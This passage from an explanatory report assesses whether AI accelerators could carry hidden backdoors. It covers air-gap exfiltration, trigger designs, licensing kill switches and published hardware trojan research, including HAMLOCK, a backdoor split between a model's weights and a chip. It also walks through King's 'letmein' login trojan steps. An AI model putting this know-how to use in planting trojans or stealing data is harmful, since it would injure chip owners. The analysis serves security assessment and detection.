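The bus and inverter cases make a hidden modem in an accelerator somewhat more believable, since they show that buyers can install connected equipment without fully understanding its connections. But buses and inverters have good reasons to contain radios, and they often operate outdoors with a mobile signal. An accelerator has no comparable reason to contain a radio, and it sits inside a steel server rather than outdoors with a mobile signal.

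### Disks, updates and discarded parts

In practice, spies have mostly crossed air gaps with USB drives. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, examined all 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. Every one used USB drives, and the company found no actual or suspected use of radio, sound, heat or similar channels. Air-gapped machines don't send reports to security companies, so some attacks have probably gone unnoticed. A later espionage group, GoldenJackal, also used USB drives to steal from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

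In a typical attack, the spies first infect an online office computer. When an employee plugs in a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto it. The employee later uses the drive on the isolated network, where the malware collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the office computer, the malware sends the files out. About half of the 17 sets could only carry information out, while the rest could also bring in orders.

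An accelerator with a backdoor could use the same route if it had taken over its server's operating system, because it could then write to any drive an administrator connected. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. The spies would still need to control a computer that the drive was later plugged into, or have someone collect the drive.

Owners have to bring drivers, firmware and training data into the cluster, but they can make this traffic one-way by using write-once discs and destroying them inside the facility. This stops data from leaving on the discs, though a malicious update could still bring instructions in.

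Data can also leave in broken parts, which are easy to overlook. A backdoor could save a key in the accelerator's firmware chip. If the card then fails, or the backdoor makes it fail, the owner may return it to the maker under warranty with the key still stored on it. Firmware chips usually hold megabytes, which is plenty for keys but far too little for a large model. Disks are more dangerous because they may contain the model's weights. A careful owner destroys both the firmware chips and the disks, even though this means giving up the refund.

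### Which payloads remain practical

Stealing a large model from an air-gapped cluster requires a hidden modem or a storage device that leaves the site. Shielding the room and strictly controlling disks and discarded parts blocks both, unless an insider helps.

Small secrets are much harder to contain, but an air gap makes them less useful because an outsider with a stolen password can't log in over a network. A spy could still use a stolen signing key to sign software that other machines will trust. A few bits of information about the site's work could also be valuable.

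Most covert channels are of little use for tracking a chip, because a spy with a receiver a few meters away already knows where the chip is. A hidden modem would be useful, since the phone network can estimate the modem's location.

An attacker only needs to get a short message into a machine to shut it down remotely, so a nearby radio transmitter or a malicious update might be enough. Shielding the room blocks the radio signal but doesn't stop the update.

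## What could a backdoor do without sending anything out?

Firewalls and air gaps block messages, but a backdoor that makes a chip give wrong answers or stop working on a preset day doesn't need to send any, and it may not need to receive any either.

### Triggers that need no connection

A date is the simplest trigger, but an accelerator usually gets the date from its server. The owner of an isolated machine can therefore set the server's clock forward five years and see whether anything breaks.

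A circuit that counts its own clock cycles would not respond to this test. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter runs out in under three seconds, but every extra bit doubles the time, so 57 bits are enough for three years:

2⁵⁷ cycles ÷ 1.5 billion per second ≈ 96 million seconds ≈ 3 years

The counter loses its count when the power goes off, unless the circuit saves it in memory that keeps data without power. A trigger could also rely on wear instead of a counter. Transistors slow down as they age, and *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* mentions an earlier design in which aging activates a hidden circuit. Restarting the server would not reset such a trigger, but its designer could predict only roughly when it would activate.

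The same paper describes a trojan that heats part of the chip until the transistors there change enough to start the malicious behavior. According to the paper, this is hard to control in complex circuits because the chip's power management interferes. A circuit that reads the chip's existing temperature sensor would be simpler, but an attacker would need some control over the cooling or the workload to activate it at a chosen moment.

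A pattern in the data gives an attacker more control, because the owner unknowingly carries the command into the isolated site. The pattern has to be long enough not to appear by chance. If each of 10,000 accelerators checked a trillion random values per second, a particular 64-bit pattern would turn up somewhere in the cluster about every half hour, while a particular 128-bit pattern would be unlikely to appear in the lifetime of the universe.

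The attacker also has to get the pattern to the chip intact. Software converts text from a web page into numbers before the chip receives it, so the attacker would have to know how that software works. The weights of a downloaded model are easier to use because they may reach the chip unchanged.

### Shutdown by command and by license

Isolation protects a chip that shuts down on command, because the command has to reach it, but it would disable a chip that runs only while someone keeps renewing its permission.

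*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes the renewal method because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places. Each of the chip's security blocks would work like this:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It issues a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
3. The authorizer uses a secret key to produce a license that is valid only for that nonce.
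4. The block verifies the license and increases its allowance. Without a recent license, it disables the circuitry around it.

To remove the switch, an owner would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control. An air-gapped site would have to carry nonces out and licenses in to keep its chips running, and repeat this after every restart.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a license that suits isolated sites better. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, has a license number and allows a fixed amount of clock cycles. A 30-day license for a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would allow about 3.9 quadrillion cycles. The chip stores the license number and adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip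 halts unless there is another valid license in its memory. It rejects any license whose number is not higher than the last one it used, so the owner can't reuse an old file. An owner could bring in a year's licenses on one disc, and nothing would have to leave the site.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip without a current license could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down completely. It recommends licenses for exports to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module for all high-performance data center AI chips. The module would block a chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, a current license. An isolated chip could therefore also be blocked if its owner never installed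 firmware updates.

These are published policy proposals, not descriptions of hidden features in chips on sale. Isolation provides some evidence against a hidden license. If a chip secretly needed a new license every month, an air-gapped cluster would stop within a month, unless the licenses arrived inside software updates. If the cluster has run for three years without updates, its chips don't have a license that would have expired in that time, though they could still have a counter set to stop them after four years.

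### Foster's licensing proposal

The Chip Security Act would let authorities find diverted chips but not disable them, as Infobae points out. Representative Bill Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a licensing bill in the new year. It would require a chip's license to pass a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

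Much depends on what "connect" means. If an unlicensed chip were only blocked from joining a network, a smuggler could still use it in an isolated cluster. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, which was Foster's earlier goal, would also affect isolated machines, but it would be technically harder than verifying a chip's location, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster has announced the new bill but not introduced it, so these details remain open.

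### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

A chip that keeps running but produces wrong results may do more harm than one that stops. Researchers have shown several ways to build a chip that does this, though none of the three experiments described here used a commercial GPU.

One method builds on backdoors in AI models, which make a model misclassify any input containing a chosen mark, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. Scanners can sometimes detect these backdoors by examining or testing the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip, so that the model looks harmless by itself.

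The attack altered the weights of one to three neurons, the units of a neural network that each output a number, so that their outputs became unusually high only when an image contained a 3-by-3-pixel square. The model still classified the marked image correctly on an ordinary chip. On a chip with the trojan, one small circuit detected the high outputs and another raised the score of the wrong answer the attacker chose.

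The tests used four standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Without the malicious hardware, the models gave the attacker's answer for marked images at most 0.6% of the time. With it, the one-neuron version succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 3 percentage points. Two programs that scan models for backdoors detected none of the altered models.

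The added circuits were tiny, but the researchers estimated their size and power use with chip-design software for an older 45-nanometer process and did not measure a manufactured chip. They studied custom chips for small devices and explicitly excluded commercial GPUs.

The method would be harder to use on a GPU. In a chip built for one model, the same circuit always computes a given neuron, so the designer knows where to put the trojan. A GPU's software spreads the work across thousands of similar units. Amgain and colleagues suggest that on flexible accelerators, an attacker who controls the vendor's software could assign the chosen neurons to the infected units. A GPU vendor controls that software, but a rogue foundry normally doesn't.

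Somebody also has to alter the model. This is hard if a company trains its own model and never gives anyone else access, but much easier if it downloads a free one.

### Multipliers that wear out early

The aging attack needs no extra circuit. Multipliers are made of adders, which take three input bits and produce the same sum whatever the order of the inputs. Swapping two input wires therefore doesn't affect the answer, but it changes which transistors are under electrical stress. A malicious supplier could choose the wiring that puts the most stress on the multiplier's slowest path. The transistors on that path would slow down early, and eventually the multiplier wouldn't finish before the chip reads its result.

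Chip designers leave a safety margin for normal aging. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* simulated circuits in a 22-nanometer process and assumed a margin large enough for four years of normal aging. In one type of 8-bit multiplier, rewiring every adder on the slowest path added 29% to the delay after four years, compared with normal aging. When the attack rewired all the adders, 16% of possible input pairs could give a wrong answer by then, compared with 35% in a 16-bit multiplier.

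Models kept their accuracy for the first few years, until the multipliers had used up the margin. After four years, average accuracy had fallen by 51% for image networks and 14% for a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The transformer was tested on a simple task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, and the paper predicts larger losses on harder language tasks.

GPUs contain many multipliers, so the basic idea applies to them. The figures may not apply, because they come from simulations of a fixed margin in an older manufacturing process. An operator could also run a failing chip at a lower clock speed, which gives its multipliers more time to finish, or replace it within four years. The attack is much better at ruining a chip's reputation than at disrupting a particular project on a particular day.

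### A counter on a reprogrammable chip

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, tested their trojan on a physical field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture. They used FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a small neural network into a circuit design for an FPGA. They imagine a rogue employee or supplier modifying the compiler so that it adds a counter and a few other components to the network's last layer.

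In the most damaging version, the counter activated the trojan at the fifth image, and from then on the network gave the same answer every time. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 10% on handwritten digits and from 84% to 10% on small color photographs, no better than guessing among ten categories. Milder versions acted only on every fifth image or swapped the scores of two categories, and the smallest drop in accuracy was 0.9 percentage points. The chip's speed hardly changed, and its power use stayed within 9 milliwatts of normal.

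FINN's own checks missed the trojan because they test one input and then reset the circuit, so the counter never reached five. Any test on a few dozen images without a reset would have exposed it, but an attacker could set the trigger to a much higher count.

Changing a compiler can't add circuits to a finished GPU, and a GPU doesn't have a separate circuit for each layer of a network. The trojan's counter is the part that applies most directly to GPUs. A factory test that lasts a few hours can't reveal a trojan whose counter takes months of use to run out.

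### What sabotage could achieve

A backdoor could occasionally crash a training run. Large runs already fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, roughly one every three hours. One extra crash a day would raise that rate by about 13%, which an operator might well attribute to chance. But operators regularly save the state of a run and can restart from the last copy. If each crash sets the run back 45 minutes, the extra one wastes only about 3% of the day. Frequent crashes could do much more damage, but the operator would then start looking for the cause.

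Corrupting the model without crashing the run is harder to plan. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps, so a small random error in one step may have no lasting effect. A large error can suddenly worsen the model's performance on its training data, which operators watch for.

A backdoor that produced wrong outputs on chosen inputs would be more valuable to a spy or an army. A system that identifies vehicles in satellite images could be made to miss any vehicle with a particular marking on its roof. Making a language model write subtly insecure code would require more than forcing a single word, because the surrounding words have to make sense too. A small circuit couldn't compose such code, so most of the backdoor would have to be in the model's weights.

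A backdoor could also weaken encryption. Suppose a circuit that should choose a 128-bit key at random varies only 32 of the bits. The key still looks random, but anyone who knows the other 96 bits can find it in at most 4.3 billion guesses, which a single GPU could make quickly. The attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted data, which rarely leaves an air-gapped site except perhaps in backups or over encrypted links between sites. Servers also usually generate their important keys on the CPU, not the accelerator.

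### Checking the answers

The obvious way to catch wrong answers is to do the work again, but what this catches depends on which chip repeats it.

| Where the owner repeats the work | One-time glitch | Defect in one chip | Data-triggered trojan in every chip of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chip | Exposes it | May miss it | Misses it |
| Another chip of the same model | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it |
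| Another company's chip | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the work includes the trigger |

A trojan triggered by a counter is easier to catch than one triggered by data, because two chips with different histories will probably reach the count at different times, and their outputs will differ in between.

Repeating every job on a second company's chips would roughly double the cost, so an owner might repeat only a random sample. If a trojan corrupts one job in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one bad result. If the trigger appears in only one job in a billion, a sample of that size will almost certainly not include it.

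A mathematical shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm makes it practical to check far more of the work. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two square arrays of numbers, A and B, and reports the product C. The owner picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and uses a different chip to test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, this test exposes the error at least half the time. After 20 tests with different random columns, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 arrays the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while all 20 tests take about 6 billion. The owner can test every product, so a rare trigger doesn't make the trojan harder to detect. The test would expose a HAMLOCK-style change to the scores if the scores came straight from such a multiplication.

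Rounding complicates all these comparisons. Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, so two chips without a trojan can give results that differ in the last few digits. The owner has to ignore small differences, and a trojan that made only small errors could go undetected. Small errors are less useful to a saboteur, though they could still change which answer is chosen when two are nearly tied.

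### Faults that look like sabotage

Even if an owner finds a wrong answer, an ordinary fault may have caused it. Some chips miscalculate without crashing or reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its training run to this kind of fault.

In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores, the separate processing units in a CPU, per several thousand machines. One of these cores made a consistent error in AES, a standard encryption method. It could decrypt data it had encrypted itself, but any other core got gibberish. An investigator who already suspected a backdoor could easily have taken this for sabotage.

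An investigator could just as easily mistake a backdoor for an ordinary fault. Amgain and colleagues note that a trojan that acts only rarely, perhaps after months of use, would look like a random hardware glitch. The investigator would then have to rule out an ordinary failure, which is much harder than spotting an obvious attack.

Comparing many chips helps identify the source of an error, because manufacturing defects and wear differ from chip to chip. If a thousand accelerators all give the same wrong answer to the same input, the cause is probably in their shared design or software. That still doesn't prove the error was deliberate. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong. Every affected chip made the same errors because a table in the chip had mistakenly been left without a few entries.

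A trojan in a single chip meant for one customer would be even harder to identify, because it would look like an isolated defect. The operator would probably replace the chip and return it to the maker or destroy it, losing the evidence either way.

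## Can a malicious circuit be hidden in an accelerator?

The sabotage experiments all assume that somebody has already put the malicious circuit into the chip. With a commercial accelerator, that person would have to get it past everyone else who works on the design.

### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do. Engineers turn this into design code that describes the circuits, and add ready-made blocks from other companies. Software converts the code into logic gates (small circuits that combine ones and zeros) and the wires between them. Layout engineers then give each gate and wire a position. The factory receives the layout as a huge collection of plain shapes, uses it to make masks (the stencils for printing each layer), and builds the chip.

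| Stage | Who could make a change | What they would need to know | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Senior designers or managers | What an attacker will want years later | Everyone who builds or tests the function |
| Design code | A designer, or an intruder in the company's network | How the nearby circuits work | Colleagues who review and test the code |
| Bought-in blocks | The supplier | How the buyer will connect the block | The buyer's engineers, if they can read the code |
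| Layout | Layout staff, a contractor or corrupted design software | Which wires carry which signals | Engineers who compare the layout with the design |
| Masks and fabrication | The mask maker or the factory | The same, worked out from unlabeled shapes | Whoever tests or dissects finished chips |

Blocks bought from another company are a weak point because the buyer and seller may each assume that the other has dealt with security. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined a block from NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The block receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the accelerator, including parts that move data in and out of memory. In simulation, it accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining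 request went to an unused address.

Hasan and colleagues do not claim that any product is exposed, because the company that builds the block into a chip may check permissions elsewhere. But a supplier who left out a permission check on purpose could give the same explanation.

### King's malicious processor

In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues, in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, changed the design code of Leon3, an open-source processor. Their most striking attack lets an outsider log in without knowing anyone's password:

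1. The attacker sends the computer a network packet it did not ask for.
2. The operating system reads the packet to check it for errors. As the bytes pass through the processor, the trojan recognizes a preset sequence.
3. The trojan loads the rest of the packet into a reserved corner of the processor's own memory as a hidden program. The operating system discards the packet.
4. The hidden program watches for somebody logging in with the password "letmein" and changes the result of the password check to "correct".
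5. After the login, the hidden program removes itself.

The trojan took 117 extra lines of design code and 1,341 extra gates, an increase of 0.08% on a processor of about 1.79 million gates. It could be so small because the attacker supplied most of the attack later, as software, which also meant the same gates could support different attacks.

The team ran the login attack on a reprogrammable chip at 40 MHz with the Linux operating system, which showed that the attack works on a complete, if slow, computer. The test did not show that anyone could get the circuit past a company's reviewers, since the researchers alone controlled the design. A firewall that denies incoming traffic by default would drop the packet, but King and colleagues note that the hidden program could arrive in other data, such as the first block of a USB drive.

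### Becker's altered transistors

A factory would struggle to add King's circuit because it would have to fit more than a thousand gates into a finished layout and wire them together. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended from a 2013 paper) presents a trojan that adds no gates or wires.

Transistors work because manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Different dopants give a region a surplus or a shortage of electrons. A factory can fix a circuit's output permanently at 1 or 0 by swapping the type of dopant in a few places, without changing the designer's wiring above it.

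The target was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs use to make encryption keys. Its last stage produces each number by using AES to encrypt a value c with a key K:

random number = AES(K, c)

Both K and c are 128 bits long and normally change constantly. The trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. With n = 32, as in the weakened key described earlier, the factory would have to alter 224 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), 128 for K and 96 for c. It would change 4 of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop, for a total of 896.

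AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the weakened numbers still passed NIST's standard tests for randomness. Intel's generator also tests itself whenever it powers up, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. The attacker can pass this test by trying different fixed values on an ordinary computer until one gives the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average.

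Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not report making a chip. They showed that a trojan can defeat a self-test, but they needed Intel's published description of that test. Their trojan has no trigger, so it weakens every key the chip makes. They expected the changes to be nearly invisible under a microscope, but Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon saw such changes in a real test chip (*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, 2014). This method can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer.

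### The A2 trojan

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, went further and manufactured their malicious chip. They wanted a trojan small enough for a factory to add to the gaps in a finished layout, and a trigger that ordinary testing would not set off. A digital counter would have needed 91 standard building blocks, so they used a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

The capacitor draws a little charge from a nearby wire every time the wire switches between 0 and 1. This wire switches when a program divides by zero, which normal software seldom does. If a program divides by zero only occasionally, the charge leaks away. An attacker's program does it hundreds of times in a row, which fills the capacitor. The trojan then changes the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges.

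Each switch first fills a small capacitor from the power supply and then connects it to the main one. The voltage on the main capacitor rises by

step = (supply voltage − present voltage) × small ÷ (small + main)

where "small" and "main" are the capacities of the two capacitors. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the main capacitor is nine times as large as the small one. The first step is 0.1 volts, the next is 0.09, and the total passes half a volt on the seventh switch if nothing leaks. In the manufactured chips, the quickest version of the trigger activated after an average of 7.4 switches. Once the switching stopped, it reset itself within a few millionths of a second.

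The attack worked on all ten chips the team tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary test programs never set it off. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area.

This is the best evidence that a factory could add a working backdoor to a processor. But the processor was a small open-source design called OR1200, and the team had laid it out themselves, so they knew which wire was which. A factory would first have to turn the shapes in the layout back into a list of gates, using software that chip companies already have for checking layouts. It could then simulate the chip to find a wire that rarely switches, and run test programs to work out which flip-flop holds the privilege bit. Yang and colleagues identified the bit this way in a version of their design with the names removed.

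The attacker also has to run a program on the finished chip. Anyone who rents time on a cloud company's accelerators can do that, but an outsider would find it much harder in a closed cluster.

### What changes with 80 billion transistors?

NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have about 80 billion transistors. At four transistors per gate, King's login trojan would account for roughly one in every 15 million. Layouts also have plenty of gaps because, according to Yang and colleagues, standard building blocks typically fill only 60% to 70% of the area to leave room for wiring. They expected their attack to be easier to build and harder to find in a large PC processor than in their small one, because the large one has more wires that rarely switch.

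They saw one difficulty, which is worse in an accelerator. Large processors contain several copies of the same circuit, and a trojan attached to one copy can't detect work that the chip sends to another. The full Hopper design has 144 main computing units, of which the H100 server module uses 132. NVIDIA disables the other 12, partly so that it can still sell chips with defects. If it chose the 12 at random, a trojan in a single unit would be disabled in one chip out of twelve.

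An attacker can avoid this problem by targeting something the whole chip shares, such as its clock, its reset signal or its security processor. These are good places for a kill switch but less useful for corrupting one particular calculation.

### Finding something worth stealing

A spying circuit has to recognize valuable data. King's team also wrote a hidden program that steals passwords, and found that the main difficulty was locating them "within a swamp of random data". The hidden program waited for another program to display "Password:" and then recorded what the user typed next. The team tested this only in a simulator. Password theft also requires keeping the hidden mode active all the time, which slowed the team's test programs by an average of 13% in a separate experiment with the login attack.

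An accelerator's memory contains fewer clues. Model weights are long runs of small, unlabeled numbers, and their location depends on the software. An H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, or all 96 gigabytes of its memory in 24 milliseconds. A leak of 1,000 bits per second could carry only one bit for every 32 billion the chip reads, so the circuit would have to be extremely selective. To pick out an interesting customer's question, it would need information about how that month's software arranges text in memory.

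Encryption keys are an exception. Designers usually send them through dedicated circuits that stay in the same place for the life of the chip. Becker's trojan makes the key predictable, so it doesn't have to find the key.

King's method also gets around this problem, because the hardware only provides access and the attacker can send in new software whenever the data format changes. That makes surveillance much more practical, but the attacker has to get the software in and the results out past the owner's defenses.

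### Revisions and colleagues

Design revisions make it harder for a factory to keep a trojan in a chip. When the designer corrects an error or moves a block, the new layout may fill the gap that held the trojan, and the factory has to find its target wires again. A vendor can carry malicious code forward with the rest of the design, though every new version gives engineers another chance to ask what the code does.

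Secrecy depends heavily on how many people have to know. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of talking. The chance that somebody talks within a year is about 5% with five people and about 87% with 200. A sabotage circuit of a few dozen gates might need only a handful of insiders, while a general surveillance system would need people to write its software, test it on each new chip generation and run the servers that receive the data.

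This argument is weaker if the engineers don't realize what they are building. Hundreds of people can work openly on a test function while only a few know that somebody plans to misuse it.

### The vendor and the factory

The vendor could hide a malicious circuit much more easily than the factory could. It knows what every wire does, writes the tests, and controls the firmware and drivers. If an outsider finds something odd, the vendor can call it a debugging feature. The factory has to work from unlabeled shapes, can't rely on changes to the software, and has no innocent explanation for a gate that isn't in the customer's layout.

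A malicious factory has an advantage over a malicious vendor because it receives the files after the designers have finished reviewing the code and comparing it with the layout. It has to deceive only the people who examine finished chips, whereas the vendor would have to deceive its own staff.

Neither NVIDIA nor the factory that makes its chips can easily target one country with a silicon trojan. A set of masks prints the same circuit on every chip, and the factory may not know who will buy them. The H20 is generally understood to be a Hopper chip with many of its computing units switched off. NVIDIA announced Hopper in March 2022, more than a year before the export rules that led to the H20. A hidden circuit in the H20's silicon would therefore probably also be in chips sold to American companies, unless NVIDIA had paid for a separate set of masks. NVIDIA could still put a dormant circuit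 in every chip and enable it only in the H20, using the kind of permanent setting that switches off computing units.

### The ProASIC3 test interface

Some chips contain powerful functions that their buyers don't know about. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported one in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip made by Microsemi and sold for military and industrial use. The function was in the silicon and protected by a secret key, which the researchers extracted in about a day by measuring the chip's electrical activity. Anyone with the key and a connection to the chip's test port could disable its security, copy the owner's design or permanently damage the chip. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes the researchers' description of the function as "a previously unknown backdoor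 inserted by the manufacturer".

Microsemi denied that it had designed a way around its customers' security. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes the company as saying that the function was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. Microsemi said the facility was disabled in all shipped chips, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's own passcode. According to Evertiq, the researchers replied that customers had to program a special fuse to get that protection, and that Microsemi hadn't told them about it.

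Early news coverage blamed China, where the researchers said the chip was manufactured. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and Woods had never blamed China, and that Microsemi had since confirmed that what the two had found was the factory test interface. So the maker put the function there deliberately, but nobody has shown that it meant to spy on or sabotage its customers. Microsemi could not remove the function from chips already in use, because that would take a new chip design. The chip had been on sale for seven years before the researchers published their finding.

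### The VIA C3 and the iPhone registers

In 2018, the security researcher Christopher Domas described a hidden mode in some VIA C3 processors, which were low-power PC chips from the early 2000s. A special instruction switched the processor to a different set of commands that bypassed the usual limits on which memory a program could touch. The operating system was supposed to enable the mode first, but Domas found machines on which it was already enabled, so any program could take them over.

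VIA had mentioned the alternate instruction set that Domas called a backdoor in its data sheet, describing it as for testing and special uses and warning that it could bypass protection checks. VIA withheld the commands but told interested customers to ask for them. This partial disclosure makes the function unlikely to be a secret spying tool, even if shipping it enabled was a serious mistake.

Spies definitely used the third undocumented function. In 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its employees' iPhones and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The attackers took over each phone through a series of software flaws. To get past one of the last defenses, they wrote to hardware registers (small control locations in the chip) that Apple's firmware did not use. They could change memory that the hardware was supposed to protect by supplying data, a destination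 and a short check value. The registers appeared to belong to a processor that manages the phone's GPU.

It is not clear why Apple built the registers. Kaspersky's analysts guessed that they were for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake, but could not explain how the attackers had learned to use them. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused Apple of working with American intelligence but published no technical evidence, and Apple denied the accusation. Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update.

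These cases weaken the argument that a powerful hidden function could never stay secret in a mass-market chip. Apple had sold chips with those registers for about five years. The cases also suggest that a vendor wanting a backdoor would do best to build a test function, leave it out of the manual and protect it badly. None of the three is evidence that somebody secretly added a trojan to another company's design. In 2014, two years after the ProASIC3 finding, Becker and colleagues still wrote that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice.

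### Commercial incentives and state pressure

NVIDIA would take an enormous risk by planting a backdoor on its own initiative. It sells the same designs around the world, so a backdoor found in one country would alarm customers in the others. Because it has publicly denied building backdoors into its chips, it could also face lawsuits from investors and buyers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's leading chips, has similar reasons to be careful, because it also manufactures for NVIDIA's competitors and all of them trust it with their designs.

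A government can change a chip company's incentives by paying it, threatening it or issuing a secret order. It is unclear whether an American court could force a chip designer to add a hidden circuit, and Apple publicly fought a much narrower demand in 2016. A government could also recruit a few employees without telling the company.

Commercial incentives did not protect the customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. *The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines. Some of its engineers noticed the weaknesses, and suspicions reached the press in the 1990s, but governments kept buying. Crypto AG was a small private company that its owners could control closely, whereas NVIDIA is publicly traded and has tens of thousands of employees. Still,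 the case shows that a backdoored product can keep selling for decades despite leaks.

An intelligence agency with NVIDIA's cooperation would have little reason to ask for a new circuit. The circuit would take years to reach customers, ship to friends as well as enemies, and stay in the chip as evidence. Signed firmware can reach a chosen customer within days, and a later update can remove it.

### Triggers, sabotage and surveillance

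Hiding a simple trigger in an accelerator is entirely plausible. Yang's team built a working one on a real chip that had far less room to hide it. The vendor could easily add one. A factory would need months of skilled work to choose the right wires, but nothing about an accelerator makes that impossible.

A sabotage circuit is also plausible, especially one that stops the whole chip or weakens its encryption keys. Either kind can act on a fixed part of the design, without any knowledge of the owner's software. Making the chip give a chosen wrong answer at a chosen moment is much harder, and a factory that doesn't control the software probably couldn't do it.

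A general surveillance circuit, one that finds valuable data by itself and keeps doing so as software changes, is very unlikely. Published trojans are far less capable. A small circuit that steals keys or lets in hidden software is much more realistic, and the vendor is best placed to use it.

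## Could firmware or delivered hardware be altered?

An attacker who can't change an accelerator's silicon may still be able to change its firmware, or tamper with the server around it before delivery. Many attackers would prefer these methods even if they had access to the factory.

### Why attackers would prefer firmware

One set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and the factory then needs months to make the chips. Firmware is a file, so an attacker can test altered firmware on their own server, target one customer with it, and change or delete it later.

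For an attacker, the main drawback of altering firmware is that it leaves evidence. An investigator can often copy firmware from its memory chip and compare it with the official file, whereas inspecting silicon closely usually destroys the chip. A routine update may also erase the malicious version.

An AI server contains many small computers that run firmware, and each gives an attacker something different.

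| Part | What its firmware does | What malicious firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Starts the chip, manages its resources and handles its keys | Read or change weights and answers |
| CPU | Microcode controls how the processor carries out instructions | Weaken encryption keys or memory protection |
| Main board | The BIOS starts the server and loads the operating system | Change the operating system as it loads |
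| Network card | Sends and receives packets | Copy traffic, or send packets the operating system doesn't know about |
| Storage drive | Decides where data goes on the drive | Hide files, or return altered ones |
| Management controller | Runs the server remotely | Restart, wipe or reinstall the server |

Spies have targeted the firmware in some of a computer's less obvious parts. In 2015, Kaspersky described malware from a group it called Equation that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. In 2018, ESET found malware called LoJax in the startup firmware of a victim's main board.

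The management controller is probably the most useful part for an attacker who wants to send data out. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that these controllers have their own operating system, network stack and IP address. Malicious firmware on the controller could use all three, which would be hard to build into a hidden circuit in a GPU.

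### How secure boot works

Secure boot stops a device from running firmware that its maker hasn't approved. It relies on digital signatures. The maker puts the firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, h. It then uses a secret number, d, to turn the fingerprint into a signature, s. In RSA, the method that Supermicro uses for its management controllers, the calculation is in essence:

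s = the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n

The device doesn't know d, but it knows n and another number, e, which together form the public key. It calculates the firmware's fingerprint for itself and checks that

h = the remainder when sᵉ is divided by n

Suppose n is 33, e is 3, d is 7 and the fingerprint is 4. The maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the fingerprint. If someone alters the firmware and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. Anyone could work out d from numbers this small, but Supermicro's n has more than 1,200 digits, and no practical way to do this is publicly known for a number that large.

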